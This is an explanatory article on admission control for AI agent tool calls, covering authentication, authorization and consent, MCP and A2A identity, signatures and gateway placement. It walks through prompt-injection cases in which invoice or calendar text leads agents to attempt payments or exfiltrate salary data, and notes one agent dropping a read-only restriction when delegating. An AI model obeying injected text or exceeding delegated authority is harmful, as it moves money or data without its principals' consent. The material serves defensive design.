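# Admission control for AI agent requests and tool calls

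## What an admission check decides and what goes wrong without one

Admission control means deciding whether to accept a request before acting on it. When the request comes from an AI agent, the decision depends on who produced it, whether that party has the authority to ask for the action, and whether a person has approved the action if approval is required. Banks and operating systems have long made similar decisions about human users and ordinary programs. Agents make these decisions harder because they choose what to request, partly based on text that strangers may have written.

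An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model produces only text, so to have any effect it must emit a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Software outside the model then reads, changes or sends something in response. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the moment when a system has to settle identity, permission and policy. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

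Those repositories use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application that the user runs, called the "host", opens a separate client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, allows the model to find and call tools on its own initiative. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of that interaction to whoever builds the application. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent. A server can ask the user a question during a call, but the answer comes back through the client, so the server has little means of checking the host's consent procedure. The version of 28 July 2026, announced on the project's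 blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), also removed sessions, so a server must now judge each request from what the request carries or from records held elsewhere.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers traffic between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a fixed format. Another agent can look up the card and hand over a task without a person arranging it. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version, with signed agent cards, came out in March 2026. The protocol has since moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, as the Agentic AI Foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

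### The running example

Priya, an accounts clerk, asks her firm's purchasing agent to pay supplier invoice 1182 for €4,800. The agent produces a tool call for a transfer, with the amount, the supplier's account and the invoice number as arguments. The purchasing agent is the originator, meaning the user, application or agent that produced the request, not one that only forwards it. The call goes to the firm's gateway. This is the admission point, which decides whether to let a request into the system. If the gateway admits the request, a payments agent run by another company carries it to the bank's transfer service. That service is the execution endpoint, and it either makes the transfer or refuses to.

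The gateway applies a permission policy, the firm's rules on which originators may request which actions. The purchasing agent may request transfers of up to €10,000 to registered suppliers, but not unattended, that is, with no user present. Any transfer above €1,000 also needs consent, meaning explicit agreement to that particular transfer by the user or the account owner. Invoice 1182 is well under the €10,000 limit and Priya is at her desk, so if the supplier is registered, consent is the only requirement left to check. Her opening instruction does not establish consent, because she gave it to the purchasing agent and the gateway receives only the agent's version of it.

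### Three questions

Authentication establishes who is asking, authorization determines whether that party may ask for this action, and consent means that a person agreed to it. People easily confuse the three because ordinary software often checks them almost at once. For example, a customer who signs in to a bank's website and presses "pay" has shown identity, authority and agreement within a minute. When an agent acts between the person and the software, any one of the three answers can be wrong while the other two are right.

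Suppose another program on Priya's computer sends the gateway a request to pay invoice 1182 and puts the purchasing agent's name on it. The gateway looks up that name in the policy and finds that the payment is allowed. It then asks Priya to approve the payment, and she does because she knows the invoice. The request is accurate except for the sender's name. Even if the money reaches the right supplier, a program that nobody at the firm has vetted has moved it, the records name the wrong originator, and the firm may pay twice when the real purchasing agent sends its own request.

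If the supplier behind invoice 1182 is missing from the register, only authorization fails. The request does come from the purchasing agent, and Priya does want to pay, but the rule about registered suppliers is the firm's, and a clerk cannot waive it by approving the payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an approval as a confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the user has delegated to the agent. It also keeps everything the user delegates within organizational policy. On that account, Priya's approval can expand what the agent may do for her, but only within the firm's limits.

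Consent can be the only check that fails. Suppose Priya asks only for invoice 1182 to be checked against the purchase order. The purchasing agent finds that the two match and then requests the transfer. The agent is genuine, the supplier is on the register, the amount is within limits and a user is present, but nobody has agreed to pay.

### What signatures and access tokens prove

Signatures and access tokens are the usual tools for answering these questions, but both prove less than people tend to assume. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a short value from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then test that value against the message. A successful test shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact message, because any change to the message would make the test fail. It doesn't show whether the signer had the right to make the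 request or whether the key was stolen.

An access token is a credential that a program presents to a service instead of a password. It typically carries a scope (the kinds of action it allows), an audience (the service it is for) and an expiry time. Most such tokens come from OAuth, a framework with four roles. The resource owner can grant access, the client requests it, the authorization server issues the token, and the resource server accepts the token and does the work. In the example, the firm owns the account, the payments agent is the client, the bank runs the authorization server, and its transfer service is the resource server. Anyone who has a copy of a plain "bearer" token can use it. Proof of possession prevents this by tying the token to a secret key that the presenter must show it holds.

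None of this ties a token to a particular payment. *Who Approved This Request?*, a talk by Jiang, Li and colleagues at the 126th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a user who asks for a refund of up to $50 on order 123. A malicious agent changes this to a refund of at least $5,000 on order 125. The executing service receives a valid token with a general scope for payments and refunds $5,000. Authentication identifies who called the service, but not who originated the request. The token shows a general permission and the key shows that the caller is the token's rightful holder, but the service never received the $50 limit in a form it could check. The talk proposes an admission assertion, a signed record of the admission decision that travels with the request.

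Their example is constructed, but the weakness it illustrates is well documented. Surapani and colleagues compared six kinds of credential, from static keys to proof-of-possession tokens and portable digital credentials, and judged none of them sufficient alone. An OAuth scope such as permission to send e-mail does not specify the recipient, the task or the person the agent is acting for.

### The confused deputy

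A program that has its own authority and acts for others can misuse that authority without anyone breaking into it. For example, a compiler may have permission to write to a computer's billing file when its user does not. The user asks the compiler to write its output to a file and gives the billing file's name. The operating system allows the write because the compiler has permission, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks an authority gets the program to use it for them. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the program's inability to tell which of its authorities it should apply to a given request.

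Agents revive this old problem because they separate roles that conventional software tends to combine. Priya asks for something, the purchasing agent chooses the action, the payments agent holds the credential that the bank accepts, and the bank makes the transfer. The bank can authenticate the payments agent without knowing what Priya requested.

The compiler's user made the misleading request openly, as an argument, but an agent may pick one up from a document, an e-mail or the output of a tool. This happens through prompt injection, in which somebody puts text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. The model takes in the user's request and the contents of an invoice as parts of one context, and which of them it follows is a matter of probability. Surapani and colleagues trace such a case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and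 one message contains text that calls for a payment. The agent delegates to a finance sub-agent and drops the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the service pays, even though nobody in the chain has forged an identity or stolen a token.

Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. An invoice can supply the amount and account number for a payment, but not permission to pay. People apply this rule without thinking, but a language model has no dependable mechanism for doing so. Training can lower the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions. Surapani and colleagues consider it a useful first filter but reject it as the only control, because compliance remains probabilistic and leaves no record of a policy decision. In their design, the model proposes an action and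 a separate component decides whether to allow it.

Other measures narrow the problem without removing it. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, because of prompt injection, agents have no direct access to secrets and instead get temporary tokens or signed messages from a trusted intermediary. An injected instruction then cannot extract the key, but it can still cause the agent to ask the intermediary to use the key. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token not meant for it and must not pass a client's token to another service. A proxy that uses one fixed identity with an outside service must also get the user's consent for each new program that registers with it, since otherwise the proxy could become a deputy for programs the user does not know about.

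In principle, an object-capability design prevents misuse of an agent's authority more thoroughly than checking its requests does. In such a design, a program can act only through specific references that others have given it, so it has no standing authority for a stranger to use. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. In practice, agents do hold standing authority, so preventing misuse depends on checking their requests.

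### A map of the parties

Surapani and colleagues track whose authority a request uses by arranging the parties in a principal hierarchy. A principal is any entity whose authority, identity or accountability bears on a tool call.

| Layer | Principal | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Priya |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | The firm, which configures the purchasing agent and sets the policy |
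| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans the task | The purchasing agent |
| 3 | Sub-agent, which takes on part of it | The payments agent |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The bank's transfer service, and the mailbox that holds the invoices |

Authority starts with the human at layer 0, within limits the operator sets, and should shrink or stay the same at each step down. The gateway has no row because the layers describe authority, not network layout, and the gateway checks authority that others hold. The payments agent fits the scheme a little awkwardly because another company runs it, so it answers to its own operator as well as to the agent that gave it the task. Surapani and colleagues allow for this, noting that real delegation branches and merges and need not follow a single chain.

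Checking calls to the mailbox matters as much as checking calls to the bank, because the content a tool returns may carry an attacker's text. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where each piece of information came from. A sound decision requires both. In the inbox case, the delegation graph would show a read-only task, and the provenance graph would show that the idea of paying came from a supplier's message.

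### Two threats and two requirements

*Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns these failures into a list of seven threats and a matching list of requirements. An "intent" here is a request that states a desired outcome and leaves the steps open. Five of the threats arise while a request passes along a chain of agents, and the other two, T6 and T7, arise where the request enters the system.

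T6 is origin spoofing. A malicious application or agent, on the same device or further upstream, fabricates a request that appears to come from the user or another legitimate originator, and downstream systems act on it. The program that used the purchasing agent's name did this. T7 is unauthorized or non-consensual origination. The originator may be who it appears to be, but it has no right to the service or runs in a disallowed execution context, such as unattended in the background, and it issues a high-impact request without valid consent. The system admits the request because it checks none of these conditions. T7 covers both the unregistered supplier and the payment that Priya never agreed to, which need quite different remedies.

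Requirement R8, origin authentication, addresses T6. The system must verifiably link each request to the identity of its actual originator, so that it can detect a forgery before admitting or forwarding the request. A login alone would not satisfy R8, because the link has to cover the request itself. R9 addresses T7 by requiring the system to check, before admission, whether the originator may request the service. The check uses the permission policy and relevant attributes such as the originator's execution context. For high-impact or irreversible actions, the system must also obtain and verify explicit user consent. If any of this is missing, the system rejects the request or escalates it to a person or a stricter check. Jiang and colleagues warn that the approval step can be bypassed when the agent triggers it and the receiver does not enforce it, which is relevant to the MCP arrangement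 above.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "originator" in two ways. They define it as the entity that produces a request, which in the example is the purchasing agent, but their reference model describes it as the party whose goals the system should satisfy, which would be Priya. The definition is more workable for an admission point, because a gateway can verify a program's key but has no comparable test for whose goals a request serves. *Intent Admission Assertions for Agentic Systems* (Jiang, 2026), a companion draft that specifies a signed assertion, also uses the term for the producer of the request, such as an application or an agent.

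The requirements have no official standing. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF, and all four authors work at Huawei. It bases its argument on scenarios and does not define a protocol or report measurements. The IETF's document tracker listed the preceding revision of *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) as an individual draft with no publication stream, so no working group had adopted it. The current revision, from June 2026, expires on 24 December 2026 unless the authors renew or replace it. Ni and colleagues also separate the identity check from the permission check, but their paper is another individual draft and three of its five authors are also at Huawei, so it adds little support. Surapani and colleagues provide stronger support because they reach the same separation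 from the wider literature on access control.

A system that meets R8 can still admit a request that an attacker has shaped. If text in an invoice leads the real purchasing agent to request a transfer, the origin is genuine, and the policy may well allow the payment. Of the three checks, only consent could then stop it, and only if Priya notices something wrong. The firm's policy does not require her consent for a transfer of €900 to a registered supplier. Read literally, R9 might require it, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse, but under the companion draft each permission policy specifies which actions need consent.

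## Choosing where the checks run

The request to pay invoice 1182 goes from the purchasing agent to the firm's gateway, then to the payments agent, then to the bank. A check at any of these points could stop the payment, but where the check runs determines which facts it can use and whether a request can avoid it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three placements: at the execution endpoint only, at the earliest point or every hop, and a combination of the two.

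### At the endpoint, along the way, or both

Checking only at the bank is the simplest design. The bank receives the amount, the destination account and the payments agent's token, but without intact evidence tied to the original request, it cannot tell whether the purchasing agent asked for €4,800 or the payments agent changed the figure. Small departures from what Priya wanted can also build up over several agents, with no earlier check to catch them. The firm therefore has to trust every party that handles the request before the bank does. This design also fails if requests can reach the bank's service by a route the check does not cover.

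Checking at the earliest point lets the gateway, for example, reject a payment to an unregistered supplier before another company learns about the invoice. Extending the checks to every hop is less attractive because each hop must then read the request and understand the rules, and a malicious hop will not check itself honestly. The payments company would have to apply another firm's policy, and that firm would have to trust it to do so. A request sent straight to the bank bypasses all of these checks.

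In the combined placement, the gateway verifies the origin and consent while it still can, and binds the result to the request. This record travels with the request to the bank, which makes the final check. Intermediaries may also verify the record where the request crosses from one organization to another. Jiang and colleagues do not trust these intermediaries and treat their checks as extra protection. The firm still has to trust the gateway and the bank. The bank can verify that the gateway signed a statement about Priya's consent, but not that the statement is true. The bank also has to agree to check records that its customer issues, which makes this the hardest of the three placements to set up.

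The combination starts at the entry point because some evidence exists only there. Jiang and colleagues argue that later parties cannot reconstruct which application produced a request, whether it was running unattended, or whether the user was present and agreed. Software on Priya's computer can detect which program opened a connection and whether her session is active, and it can show her a prompt. The bank receives "user present" only as a field in a message, which any earlier party could have filled in. The draft's scenario puts the admission point on the user's device. The firm's gateway is one step removed from the device, so it needs a trustworthy component on Priya's computer to supply these facts.

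The last check in the combination runs at the endpoint because a gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, while every transfer ends at the transfer service. The draft's requirement R5 (non-bypass enforcement) therefore makes the execution endpoint responsible for enforcing the limits even on direct calls. The draft gives the example of a tool server that callers can reach without going through the gateway.

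Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools without any authentication. Most of these open servers looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a firm's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, cites a count of over 21,000 public endpoints and found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 servers he audited. Some servers use a fixed key instead of OAuth, so the share open to everyone may have been lower. Both studies cover only servers on the public internet, so neither measures how many servers inside company networks accept calls that skip a gateway.

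### Why encrypting each link is not enough

The parties would normally connect over TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. TLS encrypts traffic between two programs and exposes any change a third party makes in transit. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an IETF standard by Backman, Richer and Sporny, points out that these protections cover only a single connection, while the path from client to application may consist of several.

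In the example, the gateway connects to the payments agent, which has a separate connection to the bank. The payments agent decrypts the request it receives from the gateway and encrypts it again for the bank. If it replaces the supplier's account number in between, TLS does not detect the change, because TLS detects only changes made in transit. Mutual TLS, which requires both ends of each connection to prove their identity, does not help either, because the bank would only confirm that it is dealing with the payments agent.

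The protection therefore has to attach to the request itself. With an HTTP message signature, the gateway signs selected parts of the message, and the bank can verify them no matter how many connections the request passes through. The standard puts those parts into a fixed form before signing, so harmless changes such as reordered header fields do not break the signature. The signature does not cover the message body directly, so the sender must add a hash of the body and sign that too. Otherwise, an intermediary could alter an amount in the body. If a payments agent rewrites the request in the bank's own format, the gateway's signature no longer matches the new message. The bank then needs the original limits alongside the rewritten request so that it can compare the two.

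### Four practical forms

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to run a check and find a recurring trade-off. A check closer to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than one closer to the resource. The table applies this trade-off to four common forms.

| Form | Resistance to tampering | Added delay | Coverage | Context available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
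| Hook inside the agent's process | Weak, since code in the same process can disable it | Lowest | Calls made through that agent framework | Task, plan and earlier steps |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Good, if the agent cannot change it or go around it | Usually one extra network step | All calls routed through it | Tool, arguments and token, plus any task details the sender includes |
| Decision service on a separate machine | Strong, if the agent has no access to its policy or keys | A network trip for each decision | Calls that another component refers to it | Whatever that component sends |
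| Check inside the tool | Strong against the agent, but dependent on the tool's operator | Low to moderate | Every call to that tool, by any route | Often only the credential and the operation |

A hook is code that the agent framework runs before each tool call and that can block the call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI. Because the framework runs the hook, a payment request must still pass the policy even if an injected instruction persuaded the model to make it. The protection is weaker when an attacker controls the agent's process as well as the model. *Governed MCP* (2026) notes that MCP does not require the host to run a safety check before calling a tool, and that a single line of code can disable a check loaded as a library in the agent's process.

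Configuration mistakes can have the same effect. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the company's Agent Governance Toolkit as middleware, not operating-system isolation. If a developer forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, while its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Checks that run in a single process do have the advantage of speed. Microsoft puts policy evaluation there at under 0.1 milliseconds, against 5 to 50 milliseconds for each exchange between agents in a distributed system. The difference hardly matters for a bank transfer, but it could for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls in a session.

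A gateway can apply one policy to agents from different makers because MCP calls share a format. It can also scan tool descriptions and responses before the model receives them, as Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes. Making agents use the gateway is difficult. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a proxy that agents treat as the tool server, while the real servers accept connections only from the proxy's identity. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) supplements the tool's own authorization and denies an action if it cannot store a record of the decision. Because encrypted connections end at the gateway, an attacker who takes it over can read and alter every request.

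*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines a gateway with checks at the endpoint for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The agents have no network route to the Kubernetes control interface, and the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. Some rules are deliberately duplicated, such as the one against reducing a service to zero running copies, which both the gateway and the control interface enforce. The gateway can refuse a request earlier and with more context, while the control interface still refuses it if someone steals an agent's token and calls the control interface directly. The paper supports the design with worked attack scenarios but no measurements.

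Moving the decision to a separate machine protects the policy and keys from a compromised agent, but some component must still intercept the call and request a decision. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) found that agents with built-in file, shell and web tools used those tools and never called the external gateway. Zhou and Zhang point out that confining the agent's processes and network requests can cover paths like these, which checks in the agent framework may miss. The firm must choose whether to block all payments or let them through unchecked when the decision service is unreachable. Blocking is safer for transfers.

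A check inside the tool is the only one of the four that covers every route to the tool, but it usually has little information about the task. The firm also cannot add rules to a service it does not run.

### One denied call in different places

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a constructed case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and the system gives it permission only to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system labels this text as untrusted when it arrives. When the agent proposes to look up the salary in the personnel system, the check blocks the lookup because that system is outside the task and the request derives from untrusted text. When the agent proposes to send an e-mail, the check blocks that too, because the user delegated no authority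 to send anything. The check doesn't need to recognize the text as an attack to block either action. It records the e-mail decision, which the user can review and then confirm or override.

The outcome for the e-mail changes with the location of the check:

- **A guard next to the model** has the tool's name and arguments and can block the call, but it does not know that the arguments came from the invitation unless another component supplies that history. A sub-agent that calls the e-mail tool by another route avoids it.
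- **A wrapper around the tool** can enforce a rule such as "internal recipients only", but cannot tell this message from one that the user requested.
- **A gateway at the e-mail service** receives a valid token and an outside address. Without information about the chain of delegation, it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message go.
- **A guard in the orchestrator**, the agent that plans the task, can refuse for the right reason if it has the record of where each piece of information came from.
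- **A check in the e-mail service** is the only one that guarantees a refusal when a call goes around the orchestrator.

Surapani and colleagues also assess three reference configurations, using published documentation and protocol descriptions. An MCP server with OAuth 2.1 checks the token and scope of each request, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform evaluates each call against permissions for particular actions and resources. They rate both "substantial" for enforcement at the time of the call. They rate the third, an A2A workflow between two organizations, "none" because each organization enforces its own rules and the two share no decision. None of the three natively checks both a call's arguments and the steps that led to it, so the refusals in the calendar case require an additional component. The firm's payment most resembles the A2A workflow because the payments agent belongs to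 another company.

### Listing every path to the transfer service

R5 is useful only if the firm knows which side paths exist. The firm can find them by working backwards from the action it wants to protect.

1. List every way to move money out of the account. For the firm, this includes the bank's transfer service and its website, and perhaps an upload page for batches of payments.
2. For each entry, list the credentials that the bank accepts and everyone who holds them, including old scripts and saved logins.
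3. For each holder, list the programs that can make it act. Include tool servers, other agents, and any browser or command-line tool built into an agent.
4. Mark whether each path passes the gateway, and whether the bank would refuse a request that the gateway has not admitted.
5. Close or cover each unprotected path, then test it with a harmless request. Surapani and colleagues recommend answering such checklists with evidence, such as a log excerpt or test result. Repeat the exercise whenever a tool, credential or network rule changes.

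Suppose the payments company also offers its transfer function through an MCP tool server, which uses the same bank credential as the payments agent. The list might then look like this:

| Path | Passes the gateway? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to gateway to payments agent to bank | Yes | The bank verifies the gateway's admission assertion |
| Another agent finds the payments agent's card and sends it a task | No | The payments agent refuses tasks for this account without an assertion |
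| A program calls the payments company's tool server directly | No | The server accepts connections only from the payments agent, and the bank requires an assertion |
| The purchasing agent uses a browser and a saved login on the bank's website | No | The firm deletes the login and restricts the browser tool |
| The payments agent requests a transfer on its own initiative | No | The bank requires an assertion |

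The direct call to the tool server is easy to overlook because the caller needs no bank credential. The server supplies a valid one, so the bank pays and records an ordinary request from the payments company. Restricting who may connect to the server closes this path, but only the payments company can do that, so the firm should ask for proof that it has done so.

The firm has more options for paths on its own machines. Kodathala ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest: scanning the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, giving the agent a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all credentials at the gateway. None of them would stop the payments agent from requesting a transfer by itself, because it runs elsewhere and already holds a credential. If the bank cannot verify assertions, the agent can still make that request, and the firm must rely on the payments company's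 controls and any limits the bank can place on the account.

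## Verifying which agent or program sent a request

Once the firm has closed the other paths to the bank, payment requests have to go through the gateway, which must identify the program that produced each one. A request usually includes a name. Since July 2026, for example, an MCP tool call has been able to carry the client's name and version, and the sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* uses "my-app" and "1.0". These details are useful in logs, but any program can write any name there. To prove that it produced a request, a program must supply something that other programs cannot, and nearly every method relies on a secret for this.

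### What each method proves

The simplest secret is an API key, a long random string that a service issues and the caller includes in every request. *Back to the Future*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2026, points out that API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program with the key can call the service. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an attacker can copy them, and a key typically works until somebody replaces it. If the purchasing agent and a reporting script share a key, the gateway cannot tell which of them sent a payment request.

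A stolen bearer token is as easy to reuse as a stolen key, but its expiry time, audience and scope usually make it less useful to an attacker. A valid token shows that an authorization server issued it to some client, but it doesn't show that the same client is presenting it.

Mutual TLS lets a client prove its identity without sending its secret. The client presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, and signs part of the connection's opening exchange with the matching secret key. Someone who records the traffic gets nothing they can reuse. To pass as the purchasing agent, an attacker must steal the key, take control of the machine that holds it, or get the certificate issuer to certify a different key under the agent's name.

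Many firms put a load balancer in front of a service to spread traffic across several machines, and this can undo the protection. The TLS connection may end at the load balancer, which passes the client's name to the gateway in an ordinary header field. The gateway must accept that field only from the load balancer, or an attacker can forge it.

Somebody also has to issue and renew the certificates, which is awkward for programs that start and stop many times a day. Workload identity automates this for workloads, which are running programs or services. Under SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, each workload has a name that combines the firm's domain with a path such as "purchasing-agent". SPIRE, a widely used implementation, runs a helper on each machine. When a program requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process. It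 then compares details such as the user account, program file or container with a description that an administrator has registered. If they match, the helper supplies a short-lived certificate. The program therefore needs no secret of its own to start with.

To impersonate a workload, an attacker must run code that fits the registered description, steal a key before its certificate expires, or take over the machine or the issuing service. A loose description, such as "any process under Priya's account", would match many other programs. SPIFFE can supply the identity as a signed token instead of a certificate, and anyone who copies that token can use it until it expires. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is developing further standards for calls between systems. NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth usable for company agents now and describes WIMSE as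 emerging.

A firm that already uses OAuth tokens can tie them to keys with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the client sends the token and a short signed statement that contains the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the statement was signed with the key tied to the token. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key. Someone who also captures the signed statement could resend both, so the service should reject old statements and repeated numbers. DPoP shows that the caller holds the right key, but the service relies on the authorization server's checks before it issued the token to know which agent the key belongs to.

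An HTTP message signature can cover more of the request, including a hash of its body. An attacker then needs the signing key or a way to make the agent sign a request the attacker chose. Keeping the key in a hardware chip prevents copying, but malicious code inside the agent's process could still use the chip to sign requests.

These methods show that the sender holds a secret, and with workload identity the local machine also checks the running program. Attestation gives a distant party evidence about the software. A security chip or a protected part of the processor records hashes of the loaded software and signs the record with a key rooted in the hardware. A verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. To defeat this check, an attacker must exploit a flaw in the hardware or the approved software, or relay a genuine record from another machine. Including a fresh random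 number from the verifier in the record prevents the reuse of old records, and including the agent's public key ties the approved software to the key that signs its requests.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to claims such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking the identity and claims at every critical operation. An altered agent would fail the check. Every software update also changes the agent's code hashes, so the firm has to approve each new version before the agent can use it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the chip in Priya's computer cannot measure it, and the firm has to rely on the provider's evidence about the model.

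### Tying the proof to the request

A valid credential can accompany a request that its holder never made. Suppose a proxy inside the firm decrypts traffic on its way to the gateway, and an attacker controls the proxy. The purchasing agent requests €4,800 and the attacker changes the figure to €9,800, which is still below the policy's limit. The agent's token is genuine and the amount is permissible, so a gateway that checks only those two things lets the altered request through to the consent check. The result depends on what the proof covers:

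| Proof | What it is tied to | Does it expose the changed amount? |
|---|---|---|
| API key or bearer token | Nothing in the request | No |
| Mutual TLS | One connection | Only if the change happens between the two ends of that connection |
| DPoP | Method, address, time and token | No, if the amount is in the body |
| HTTP message signature | The parts that the signer lists | Yes, if they include a hash of the body |
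| Attestation | The software and any key in the record | Only if that key also signs the request |

DPoP's gap matters particularly for MCP. As Padilla describes, MCP's current HTTP transport uses a single address that accepts POST requests, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The method and address are therefore the same whether the agent looks up an invoice or pays it, so a DPoP statement made for one call would also match the other. Composio's sample call repeats the tool's name in a header field, but DPoP does not sign such fields. DPoP is still a good defence against stolen tokens, which is its purpose.

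With HTTP message signatures, the signer chooses which parts of the request to cover, so a valid signature on a payment request can leave out the amount. The gateway should keep its own list of required parts and refuse any request whose signature doesn't cover them all. For a payment, the list would include the HTTP method, the URL, the body's hash, the access token, the time of signing and a number that the gateway accepts only once. The gateway must also hash the body it received and check that the result matches the signed hash, since the signature covers only the hash that the sender supplied.

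The gateway must also get the public key from a source other than the request. If it accepts whatever key arrives with the request, an attacker can generate a new key pair and produce a valid signature. The firm therefore needs a register that links each key or certificate name to an originator. The gateway should take the originator's name from that register and reject a request that gives a different one.

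### How MCP identifies clients

*Authorization*, part of the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, builds on OAuth but makes authorization optional. Implementations that support authorization and use HTTP should follow it. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings they receive when they start.

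A client that connects to a protected server over HTTP first has to find out who can issue a token for it. When a user is involved, the process runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document.
2. The client reads the document, which identifies the authorization server for this MCP server, and then fetches the authorization server's own metadata.
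3. The client obtains a client ID, the name by which the authorization server will recognize it, unless it already has one.
4. The client records the authorization server's identifier, known as the "issuer", and generates a one-time secret. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server with a hash of the secret and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
5. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, which should come with the issuer's identifier.
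6. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded and stops if they differ by even a character. Otherwise, it exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token, again giving the address of the MCP server.
7. The client includes the token in every request to that server.

The one-time secret, used in a mechanism called PKCE, prevents someone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The issuer comparison prevents a malicious authorization server from tricking a client that uses several servers into handing over a code from another one. The Agentic AI Foundation lists this comparison among the changes in the July version. Authorization servers do not yet have to send the issuer identifier, and a client may proceed without it if the server's metadata does not indicate that it will be sent. A later version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the identifier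 mandatory. The comparison is useless if the client took the expected issuer from metadata that it never validated.

#### Why metadata documents displaced dynamic registration

An MCP client may connect to a server whose operator has never heard of it. Dynamic registration used to handle this case by letting a program send its details to the authorization server and receive a new client ID automatically. Where registration is open to everyone, the ID proves very little, because any program can register under the purchasing agent's name.

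Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* now deprecates that method in favour of client ID metadata documents. The client's ID is the secure web address of a small file that its developer publishes. The file gives the client's name and the addresses where the authorization server may send the user back. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside it exactly matches the file's address, and refuses any return address that the file does not list. An attacker would have to take over the developer's website to change those details. In the proposal behind the change, trust comes from the client's domain instead of from prior registration.

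Metadata documents are also more convenient, because the same ID works with any authorization server that supports them. With dynamic registration, the client has to register again if the authorization server changes. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol already recommended metadata documents, and the July 2026 version keeps dynamic registration only for compatibility with older systems. Clients that support every method should first use any details registered in advance, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user for the details only if none of these is available. For the firm's own agent and gateway, registration in advance is the obvious choice.

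A metadata document gives weaker proof when the client is a desktop program. The sample document in the specification lists return addresses on the user's computer and specifies no client authentication. Another program on that computer could present the same public ID and wait for the code at one of those addresses. The authorization server would fetch the genuine document and show Priya its client's name on the approval page. A client can guard against this by publishing a public key in its document and signing its token requests, which the specification allows but does not require. This works for an agent on a server, but a program that thousands of people install cannot keep one shared key secret.

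#### Tokens for one server

In steps 4 and 6, the client sends the MCP server's address to request a token for that server only, and any other MCP server must reject the token. If Priya's agent connects to a malicious server, that server cannot use the token it receives to access the firm's gateway. The client must send the address even if the authorization server does not support the feature. If the resulting token lacks the right audience, the MCP server should reject it, so the firm should test for this before relying on it.

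A token's audience restricts where the token works, but not who can use it. The July specification transmits access tokens as bearer tokens, so a copy stolen from the purchasing agent would still work at the gateway until it expired. DPoP or mutual TLS would prevent that. Even then, the token may identify only the host application, so the gateway needs further evidence to distinguish two agents that run inside it and share its client ID.

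### Agent Cards in A2A

An agent's A2A card lists its abilities, its address and how callers must prove their identity, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Callers rely on these details, which makes the card a target. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, explains that someone who substitutes a card could redirect calls to another machine, remove an authentication requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

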